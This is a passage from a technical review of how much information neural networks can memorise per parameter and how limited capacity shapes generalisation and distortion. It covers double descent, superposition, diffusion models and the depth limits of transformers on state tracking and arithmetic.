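The two lowest figures come from experiments whose training conditions limited storage. Song and Ye trained networks of about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step, and strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details. Song and Ye did not measure capacity again without these settings, so the effect of each is unknown. In the runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times, so much of the training was spent on sequences that the network had already learned. The loss was also still falling when training ended.

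The gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain. A network trained on biographies has to learn English sentences as well as facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate counts only the facts. But the experiments in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* also came out near 2, even though their networks had no sentences to learn and could see each fact up to 40,000 times. Those experiments required perfect recall, which may lower the figure, but the biography estimate counts partial knowledge and is no higher. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

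The experiments with three-token facts also lead to the claim that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict all the other claims. A network of width 19 memorised the largest set, which had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. Only 4,617 of the network's parameters lay outside its embedding table, which holds 19 numbers for each entity or relation. Those 4,617 parameters can't have stored the facts alone, since each would have had to hold about 150 bits. The table had another 316,000 parameters, and it grew with the number of entities. Counting the table, the network stored 2.2 bits per parameter.

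Capacity measurements also depend on how carefully researchers tune the training. When the same researchers adjusted only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Wider tuning reversed this. *Capacity Matters* (Changalidis and Härmä, 2025) reports another sign that training can fall short of capacity. A small transformer learned only 46,811 of 50,000 medical facts, but the same design learned 86,776 when given 100,000, so it had room for the 3,189 facts it missed in the smaller set.

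The lower estimates are therefore best read as measures of how much networks can currently store when trained with a particular method. The highest estimate shows that at least some small transformers can store 3.6 bits per parameter.

### A network with one billion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with one billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. This is enough for about 330 million random tokens at 11 bits each. The parameters themselves would take up 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

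For facts, 2 bits per parameter is the better figure, because it comes from knowledge that the networks could use to answer questions. Two billion bits would hold the details of about 42 million of the invented people, not counting their names. If each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the number would fall to about 21 million.

Ordinary text carries less information per token than random data. If a network's general knowledge of language leaves about 3 bits per token unpredicted, 3.6 billion bits would be enough to store 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly one per parameter. With the same amount of text per parameter as in the example of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this network would train on 1.9 trillion tokens, about 1,600 times as many as it could store word for word.

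Whether it could store the facts in the text is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. The estimate for the Wikidata database is far larger, at 1,000 billion parameters. However, Wikidata is a different collection, and that estimate may be too high because it came from 50 to 200 passes through the data with only partial tuning. Nobody has directly counted the bits of knowledge in real text.

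### Real text before and after the ceiling

For their second experiment, Morris and colleagues cut web pages into pieces of 64 tokens and removed all duplicates. They again trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes, and measured the loss on text outside the training set.

In these experiments, adding training text increased the test loss as the dataset approached the network's capacity, although more text usually helps a model to predict new text. Once the dataset exceeded capacity, at around 100,000 pieces depending on the network, the test loss fell rapidly. Memorisation, measured against the larger reference model, rose as the network filled up and then declined as general patterns replaced details about single pieces.

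The researchers also tried to extract the training text by giving a network the first 32 tokens of a piece and checking whether it produced the exact remaining 32. This always worked with very small training sets. As the sets grew, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for pieces outside the network's training set. A model could predict the continuations that were still correct from general knowledge of such text. Without the comparison with unseen text, they would have looked like memorisation. The result applies to text without duplicates, and a passage that occurs many times in a training set has many more chances to be stored.

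### Double descent and shared information

The rise and fall in test loss is an example of double descent. In the better-known version, researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. Test error falls, rises near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and falls again at larger sizes.

Curve fitting shows why generalisation is worst when capacity just matches the amount of data. Suppose ten points lie slightly off a straight line because of measurement errors. A straight line can't pass through all of them, so it averages the errors out. With ten adjustable terms, exactly one curve passes through all ten points, and it may swing far up and down between them. With a hundred terms, many curves pass through them all, and a training method that favours small parameters can find a smoother one. Adding points while keeping the number of terms fixed produces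 the same stages in reverse, as in the experiment on text.

The improvement beyond capacity could arise because networks short of room share information between examples, as Morris and colleagues propose. Suppose a thousand web pages include the same legal notice. A network with plenty of room could store the notice as part of each page, but a full network saves space by storing it once. The shared version also helps the network predict an unseen page that includes the notice.

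*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* provides direct evidence that networks need less capacity to memorise facts with shared structure. Some of its datasets contained symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", where one fact implies its reverse. In others, two facts together implied a third. Once the datasets had a few hundred facts, a smaller network could memorise these related facts than was needed for unrelated ones. This saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so limited capacity does not guarantee that training will find the structure.

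The test losses are weaker evidence for this explanation, for two reasons. First, Morris and colleagues also saw double descent on random data, where the sequences have no patterns in common. On new random sequences, no model can do better on average than assigning equal probabilities, and a network that has memorised its training set does worse because it makes confident, wrong predictions. When the data far exceeds the network's capacity, those predictions become less confident and the loss falls. Some of the improvement on text could have the same cause. Second, a larger dataset contains more evidence about English, which would help even a network with unlimited storage.

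Changing the size of the network while keeping the data fixed removes the second difficulty. Song and Ye did this in their experiments on modular division, where networks learned the rule first when that took fewer passes than memorising. Their timings on random labels show that memorisation slows sharply well before the data fills the network's capacity. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes, where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the data would fill. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100.

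In still larger networks, memorisation is faster. These networks show grokking, which means they get nearly all of their training questions right and only later succeed on unseen ones. (Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the start of generalisation once capacity is full.) Across ten datasets, the network size at which grokking began was typically about a third smaller than the size at which the two learning times were equal, but the two sizes tracked each other closely. On the largest tables of answers, no network size that Song and Ye tested showed grokking in all ten runs.

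These timings support a modified sharing explanation, in which a shortage of spare storage favours the rule well before the storage is full.

### Whether this happens in ordinary training

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that neither double descent nor grokking is a practical concern in training large models. Developers normally use regularisation or stop training early, and both can remove the peak in test error that defines double descent. Studies of how language and image models improve with size generally do not show this peak. Grokking appears mainly in small algorithmic tasks, and researchers who produced it with other kinds of data did so by giving the network's parameters unusually large initial values.

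The point about regularisation is well supported. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in certain linear models the best penalty on large weights removes the peak, so more data or a larger model never increases the error. It also finds that such a penalty can reduce the peak in neural networks. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) reports no second descent in small text models, but it used only one small dataset, of Shakespeare's writing.

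*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) contains a partial counterexample. Networks that classified simulated particle collisions showed double descent during training, as their test loss fell, rose and fell again. This happened with 7 million events in realistic, unequal proportions but not with 800,000 events in equal proportions. The datasets differed in both size and balance, so the comparison does not establish which difference mattered.

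The billion-parameter example suggests another reason why developers of language models rarely see the peak. It should occur at roughly one token of text per parameter, but according to Morris and colleagues, current language models train on at least a hundred tokens per parameter, which puts them far beyond it. A developer is more likely to come near the peak when adapting a model to a small specialised collection. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), repeated passes through a limited set of mathematical text improved accuracy at first, but further passes made performance worse.

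The objection therefore limits what we can learn about large language models from double descent, but it does not affect the measurements of storage. A model can be trained on far more text than it can store without its test loss ever peaking. Without a peak, though, there is no visible turning point to link generalisation in large models to the moment their storage filled up.

### Arithmetic and capital cities

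In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) tested whether small networks are more likely to learn a rule because they cannot memorise. They trained four transformers to add and subtract numbers from 0 to 9. Of the 200 possible problems, they held out four: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They tested each of these ten times, for a score out of 40. In separate runs, they trained the same designs on 50 capital cities, and then on both subjects together.

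| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Unseen problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Addition and subtraction, both subjects | Capitals, both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% and 39.4% | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95% and 97% | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% and 98% | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% and 98% | 100% |

Only the smallest network solved the unseen arithmetic problems, and it could not learn the capitals. When the networks were trained on both subjects together, the smallest failed at both, and none of the four solved any of the unseen problems. The largest network still could not solve them after 1.5 million training steps on arithmetic alone, 50 times as many as before.

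Barron and White warn against overinterpreting the smallest network's success. When they gave it problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and only 4.75% of the new subtractions. They describe what it learned as narrow extrapolation within its training range, not a general procedure for arithmetic.

It is also doubtful that a lack of storage forced the network to extrapolate. Each answer is one of at most 19 numbers, so the 196 training answers contain at most about 830 bits. Even at the 0.8 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, 1,460 parameters would hold almost 1,200 bits. The comparison between sizes is also weak because it relies on only four unseen problems, and Barron and White report each network's best score from regular tests during training that included those four. In the main runs, the largest network's learning rate was also a thousand times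 lower than the others'. Barron and White got the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with equal weight decay and no dropout, so differences in regularisation do not explain it.

The joint training is more informative about overload. The smallest network could learn arithmetic, but adding 50 facts that it had no room for reduced its accuracy even on problems in the training set. Overload can therefore harm generalisation when the surplus data is arbitrary, although it can help when the surplus follows a rule.

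### Which examples a full network loses

A ceiling in bits gives the total information a network can store, which could be a little about every example or complete copies of a few. When the training data are random sequences that all occur equally often, nothing about an example makes it more likely than the others to be lost.

Morris and colleagues trained a network with 20 million parameters on more real text than it could store, and found that it memorised the most about pieces with the rarest words. Of the 20 most memorised pieces, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in a mainly English collection. The network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

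This does not mean that a full network reliably retains rare material. The score is the number of bits a network saves compared with the reference model, and unusual text leaves more bits to save. An ordinary English sentence can score low because general patterns already predict most of it. The score also doesn't show whether the network got the remaining details right, replaced them with something more typical or lost them.

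Nguyen and colleagues' networks memorised random sequences roughly in order of frequency, most common first, so the sequences they failed to memorise were the rarest. The rare sequences they did memorise needed fewer presentations than common ones, because the networks became faster at memorising as training went on. When the researchers replaced the whole dataset halfway through training, the networks learned the new sequences faster than they had learned the originals, but forgot the originals. The largest one-layer network memorised some new sequences after a single presentation. Even with random data, then, what a network retains depends on the order and frequency of the examples as well as on its size.

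A full network stores very little that is specific to the average example. Morris and colleagues measured this by trying to tell from a model's loss on a piece of text whether the piece had been in its training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their score was 0.96 after training on 19 million pieces and 0.55 after training on 171 million, where 0.5 is chance. Even when the average score is near chance, the model may have memorised a few passages, like the Japanese one. Researchers have to build datasets whose examples differ in known ways, then test each example, to find out which ones a network loses and what it produces in their place.

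## Small models in which the distortion can be seen

In very small networks, researchers can inspect a layer to see what happens to material that doesn't fit. When a network draws shapes or writes short sentences, they can compare its output with the training data by eye. Both kinds of experiment suggest that distortion can arise when separate items share the same numbers inside a network and so alter one another. Some of these experiments also show distortion in networks with capacity to spare.

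### Three features in two dimensions

A layer outputs a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. If each feature had a number to itself, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent at most 1,000 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the layer's output, and the output is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

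A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up an unwanted part of the others, called interference.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To find the overlap of two directions, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results. For red and green this gives 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other pairs give the same. The reading for red is therefore the true amount of red minus half the green and half the blue. The network then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative readings with zero.

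| Colour | True red, green, blue | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Pure red survives because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Orange turns into a darker pure red, yellow loses half its strength, and white turns into black.

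Some of this damage comes from the way the network reads the layer. If no colour contains more than two of the three features, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour, and a more elaborate reading could recover orange and yellow. No reading can separate white from black, because both map to the same point. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition relative to a method of reading. Two features that rarely occur can share one dimension almost perfectly if the network uses ReLU, while a linear reading loses at least half of each feature's variation.

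Instead of sharing, the model could give red and blue a dimension each and drop green. Suppose each feature is either fully present or absent, independently of the others, and is present one time in ten. Dropping green then causes an average squared error of 0.1. Sharing causes errors only when two or three features occur together, which happens 2.8% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.0165. If each feature is present half the time, sharing is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Whether it is better to omit a feature or accept some distortion therefore depends on how often features occur together.

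### How interference depends on width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks of this kind on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. With enough weight decay, a network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mainly the most common ones, and ignored the rest, which accounted for almost all of its loss. When they reversed the weight decay, so that training pushed each direction towards a length of 1, a network of the same width trained on the same data represented nearly all the features, but distorted them because their directions overlapped. Its loss was lower and came mainly from this interference.

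Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

For three directions in a plane this limit is 1/2, so the triangle of colours is the best possible arrangement. When n is much larger than d, the limit is close to 1/√d. The squared error from interference is then proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. The loss of Liu and colleagues' networks followed this pattern across a wide range of feature frequencies.

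Interference varied between features. The most common features had longer directions that overlapped little, while rarer ones had shorter directions that overlapped more. This may explain why a network would distort rare material more than common material. The theory of ideal learners does not explain this for facts that all matter equally.

Interference also accumulates when many features are present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with the best-spread directions, a ReLU reading can identify any combination of up to roughly √d features. Random combinations can contain many more features, on the order of d/log n, and still be identified with a small chance of error.

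### From storing examples to storing features

The colour example assumes that the network has already learned which features to represent. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), another Anthropic study, examined how this learning depends on the amount of training data. Each example was a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number had a 99.9% chance of being zero, so a typical example contained about ten non-zero numbers. The network had to compress each example into two numbers and then reconstruct all 10,000. It had about 30,000 parameters, but no parameter values would let it reconstruct the examples accurately from only two numbers, so the training data exceeded its expressive capacity.

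With a small training set, the network represented each example in its own direction. The examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the features looked disordered. With a large set, five features formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, the researchers found no clear arrangement, and the average test loss rose to a peak before falling again, as in double descent.

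The researchers scaled every example to a length of 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. The loss in the middle region was slightly worse, at about 1.01. The networks that had learned general features omitted nearly everything else, and they could do only marginally better than 1 because five features make up about one two-thousandth of the average example's squared length.

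Henighan and colleagues published two replications alongside their paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages but at different dataset sizes. The disordered stage began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the general features appeared at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those two points, the test loss reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan's team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as common, and also found double descent, at a tenth of the dataset size.

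Jermyn also tested two explanations for the switch to general features. The first was that the network runs out of room to store examples separately in the layer. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier, but it did not. The second was that the network needs to see each feature in several combinations before it can tell the features apart. This fitted better, since networks trained on features of very different frequencies all switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, although the match was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. At least in the smallest networks, then, the switch seems to depend on how much evidence the data contains rather than on when the network runs out of room.

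In another of Jermyn's runs, the 30,000 training examples included one that appeared five times. The network memorised the repeated example by giving it a direction of its own, which displaced one of the five general features.

### Stars, hearts and shirts

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from examples, and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and denoising it in steps. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly study robots in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, but they first trained simple diffusion models to place points along the outline of a star.

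| Network | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 parameters | Erratic points | A hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | Close copies of the 20 points | The star |

Given other outlines and plenty of data, the small network drew a heart as a crude triangle and rounded the corners of a rectangle, but drew an ellipse fairly well. It kept the overall form but lost the sharp details. According to He and colleagues, the cause is limited expressiveness, and a rough count supports them. A six-pointed star has twelve corners, which 24 coordinates can describe. At 10 bits per coordinate, the description takes 240 bits, less than the roughly 290 bits that 146 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The network probably had room for a description of the star but could not compute the function that draws it. However, the comparison is by eye, and the same network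 might have drawn a better star with a better training method.

In *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), Pham, Raya and colleagues found a different kind of distortion in image models. They trained models on increasingly large subsets of four picture collections, starting with two pictures, and generated four times as many pictures as each training set contained. Models trained on small sets mostly copied training pictures, while those trained on large sets produced new pictures that were all different. At sizes in between, some models repeatedly generated the same picture even though it was not in the training set. One such picture showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the shirts in the training set had two sleeves or none.

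Pham and colleagues explain these pictures with a theory of memory in which each stored item is a hollow in a landscape and recall means rolling downhill. When two hollows are close together compared with their width, they merge into one whose lowest point lies between the two items, so recall ends at something that matches neither. The researchers caution that their models' repeated pictures need not be blends of this kind. They also found pictures from Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, that resembled a training image but had a different rug or different curtains. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

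In experiments on photographs, Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that narrower networks stopped copying at smaller training set sizes. We would expect this if limited capacity is part of why networks stop copying.

### Altered sentences

In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on text, with models from about 24 million parameters upwards. They trained these on growing fractions of a standard collection of about a billion words. They then replaced some words in the training sentences with random ones and let the models repair them. A model trained on a small fraction restored the original sentence exactly. A model of the same size trained on a large fraction restored some words but changed others, producing a new sentence. The changed words usually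 made sense and were grammatical. Larger models needed more data before they stopped restoring sentences exactly.

The comparison with unseen sentences suggests that much of this apparent distortion is omission. With enough training data, the models repaired unseen sentences just as accurately as training sentences, so they showed no sign of remembering the particular training sentence and filled the gaps from general knowledge of such text. The output differed from the original, but the network had probably not stored an altered version. The same could be true of a language model that gives a typical answer in place of a forgotten fact.

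### Typical examples come first

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a pull towards common patterns. The researchers trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings of 16 symbols, generated by an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. The networks first learned to write new strings that obeyed the grammar, and later began to copy training strings. The first strings they copied were mostly those made of common parts. Every training string was unique, so duplicates did not cause this preference. It disappeared when only the rules at the top level of the grammar varied in frequency.

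Between these two stages, the networks used the most common rules too often and the rarer ones too little, and more of their strings broke the grammar. Models trained on photographs of celebrities behaved similarly. A model with 109 million parameters trained on 10,000 faces produced more typical new faces before it began copying its training data. This stage lasted longer in a smaller model with 63 million parameters. The first faces the larger model copied had common combinations of attributes.

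A shortage of storage cannot easily explain the results with strings. The grammar allows about 6.44 billion strings, so identifying one takes at most 33 bits, and storing the whole training set takes at most about 650,000. The two main networks had 25 million and 409 million parameters. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate from the storage experiments, the smaller network could hold the training set about 19 times over. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that as copying begins, training reassigns parts of the network that had handled rare rules. If so, the cause is how training uses the network's capacity, although the milder effect in larger networks suggests that spare capacity helps.

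The preference for typical examples can be reconciled with Morris and colleagues' finding about text with rare words, because they counted bits, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a model first reproduced an entire example. A network needs fewer bits beyond general knowledge to reproduce a typical example, so it can do so sooner. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether models that predict the next token show the same preference.

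### Interference in large language models

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next. These directions have to overlap. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, for example, the largest overlap is at least 0.015.

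The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as in the toy networks. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, so doubling the width removes about 47% of it. The agreement is suggestive, but randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of about 1/width. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers contributes to the loss. They assume this contribution shrinks at a similar rate.

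Tokens are also an unusually easy case because researchers know in advance what they are. The features that represent people, places or ideas inside a language model are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from the model's internal activity. Shi and colleagues describe a reason to be cautious about such estimates. On several tests, a method whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as the fully trained version.

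Superposition also describes what a layer can represent at one moment, while facts are stored in a model's parameters. Similar interference could occur there if learning a new fact changes parameters that an old one depends on. This could explain why Wang and colleagues' smallest adapter recalled fewer facts under the heaviest load. However, they measured only the answers, and too little training could also explain the drop. To show that interference was responsible, researchers would have to find the directions that represent the facts and check whether the model confuses the facts whose directions overlap most.

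## Experiments on tasks the network cannot compute in full

Widening a network lets it store more facts with less interference, but does not let it carry out more steps in sequence. Some failures on long chains of steps therefore come from the network's fixed depth. In many well-known cases, however, a correct solution exists but training does not find it.

### Why depth limits sequential steps

Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers at every position in the text. Through attention, each position takes a weighted average of the numbers at earlier positions and then processes the result. All positions do this at the same time, using only the previous layer's output, so a calculation that depends on another position's result has to happen in a later layer. A model with 32 layers has 32 rounds of this exchange before it answers, whether the text has ten words or 100,000.

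Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by proving that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number.

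The proof assumes that the model does not read back its own output, and that the number of bits in each internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is even more restrictive on very long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. The theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a real model may still solve a hard problem when the input is short.

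### Following five items through a list of swaps

Suppose five items start in the order ABCDE, and a list gives four swaps to make in turn: places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. The order becomes BACDE, then BCADE, BCDAE and finally BCDEA. Applying the swaps one at a time takes four steps, each using the order left by the one before.

The four swaps can also be combined in two rounds. The first two swaps move A from first place to third and shift two other items forward. The last two move whichever item is in third place to fifth and shift two others forward. A network can work out both combinations at the same time in the first round, then join them in the second, which takes A from first place to fifth. Each further round doubles the number of swaps covered, so 1,000 swaps need only ten rounds.

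In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the input has steps. They proved that every system with a finite number of states has an exact shortcut whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so longer inputs still need more layers.

Some systems have exact shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. With three items, every reordering is a combination of two moves, rotating all the items by one place and flipping the last two. A flip reverses the effect of later rotations. To find the net rotation, we count the rotations that follow an even number of flips and subtract those that follow an odd number. For the moves rotate, flip, rotate, rotate, flip, rotate, this gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The two flips also cancel, so the items end where they began. Attention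 can do this kind of counting over any number of moves in a fixed number of layers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for all "solvable" systems, which break down into counters and resettable memories. The system of reorderings of five items does not break down this way. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in the class NC¹ can be rewritten as one about tracking the order of five items, so if a fixed-depth transformer could do this for lists of reorderings of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

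*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses computer code to sort tracking problems into four levels of difficulty. The table combines the paper's theory with its tests of leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models.

| What the code does to a variable | Can a fixed-depth transformer track it at every length? | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it once | Yes | Do well |
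| Replaces it with a new value | Yes, given enough numerical precision | Do well |
| Updates it from its own value, as in x = x + 5 | Yes, given enough numerical precision | Get much worse as the code gets longer |
| Copies or swaps values between variables | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Fall to near zero on the hardest problems |

The "yes" answers in the second and third rows apply to an idealised form of attention. Only the last row describes an impossibility, so the theorem cannot explain why the models get worse on the third level. In the same study, transformers trained from scratch failed on longer inputs even at the easiest level, where a solution for every length provably exists. At the hardest level, they failed even at the lengths used in training.

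### Shortcuts that fail outside the training range

Liu, Ash and colleagues had more success at the hardest level. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using random sequences of 100 steps. For every system, including the reorderings of five items, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same length. Training was unstable, and other runs did worse.

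Results may differ between studies partly because some training data reveals the current state more often. In these runs, the researchers gave the correct state after every step. When they revealed it only occasionally, transformers sometimes failed to learn to track five items, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running record at each step, still succeeded. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same kind of task in the form of computer code that prints some of its variables as it runs. Transformers failed on this version, but some recurrent networks succeeded.

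The learned shortcuts were also fragile. One of the simplest systems is a switch that each input either flips or leaves alone. A transformer can find the switch's final position by counting the flips and checking whether the count is even. The training sequences had flips at half their steps on average, so only about one sequence in 1,000 had more than 65 flips. The transformer's accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of flips, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. The LSTM made no errors in any of these tests.

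The network probably learned to count but memorised which counts are even. The exact solution in the proof also needs a stored list of even and odd counts, unless the network has a component that repeats at regular intervals. A network can therefore learn most of a rule and still depend on brittle memorisation for one part of it.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined what happens inside the network. They trained language models, mainly one with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences of 100 reorderings. They tested which layers contained the answer, and replaced parts of the internal calculation to see which affected the output. Some models combined neighbouring reorderings in groups that grew exponentially from layer to layer, much like the two-step solution above. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules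 out half of the 120 possible orders, and then used a similar grouping method to choose among the rest.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length, and accuracy then dropped steeply. Models that used the even-or-odd test still got that part of the answer right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. These errors are a form of distortion, since the output keeps an easily computed property of the right answer and loses the rest. Which method a model learned depended on its design, its starting parameters and even the order of the training data, but not on its size.

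### Arithmetic from fragments and rules of thumb

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

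Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into linked steps to see how the model reached its answers. For 7 × 49, the steps include 7 × 9 = 63, carrying the 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which give 343. They checked how often each partial result, together with all the steps leading to it, had appeared in training. These fragments were much more common in training for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They conclude that the model matched familiar fragments and had not learned a general method. However, this evidence is a correlation, and problems made of common fragments may also be easier in other ways.

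The models also learned partial rules. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. It can often estimate the first digit in a similar way. An answer with these two digits right looks nearly correct, although the model has skipped most of the multiplication.

These experiments do not show that transformers cannot multiply. Dziri and colleagues say that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, and Bai and colleagues' two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication when trained differently.

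*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four released models, with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, solve short arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, one neuron (a single number inside a layer) is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron has a small effect, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score.

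About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's performance. The researchers could match 91% of them to a recognisable rule of thumb. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

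A lack of storage probably doesn't explain this method. There are about 500,000 additions with a total of at most 1,000, and storing every answer would take about 5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits. The rules of thumb also appeared early in training and built up gradually. The models may use this method because they represent a number such as 226 as a single token, so its digits are not separate inputs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

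### The output bottleneck

A language model has another expressive limit at its final layer, where it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary from a short list of numbers. The list often has a few hundred or a few thousand entries (the hidden dimension), while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

Suppose the hidden dimension is 1 and the vocabulary has three words, "hot", "warm" and "cold". The final layer multiplies a single number by a fixed weight for each word, say 1, 0 and −1. "Hot" scores highest when the number is positive and "cold" when it is negative, but "warm" can never score highest. With two dimensions, we can place any number of words around a circle, and the model can give any one of them the highest score by producing a vector that points towards it. But it cannot make two words on opposite sides of the circle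 likely and all the others unlikely.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves in general that a model whose hidden dimension is too small must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however it is trained. The threshold depends on the table of true log probabilities for every next token in every context. The hidden dimension is too small if it is less than the table's rank minus one, where the rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the table.

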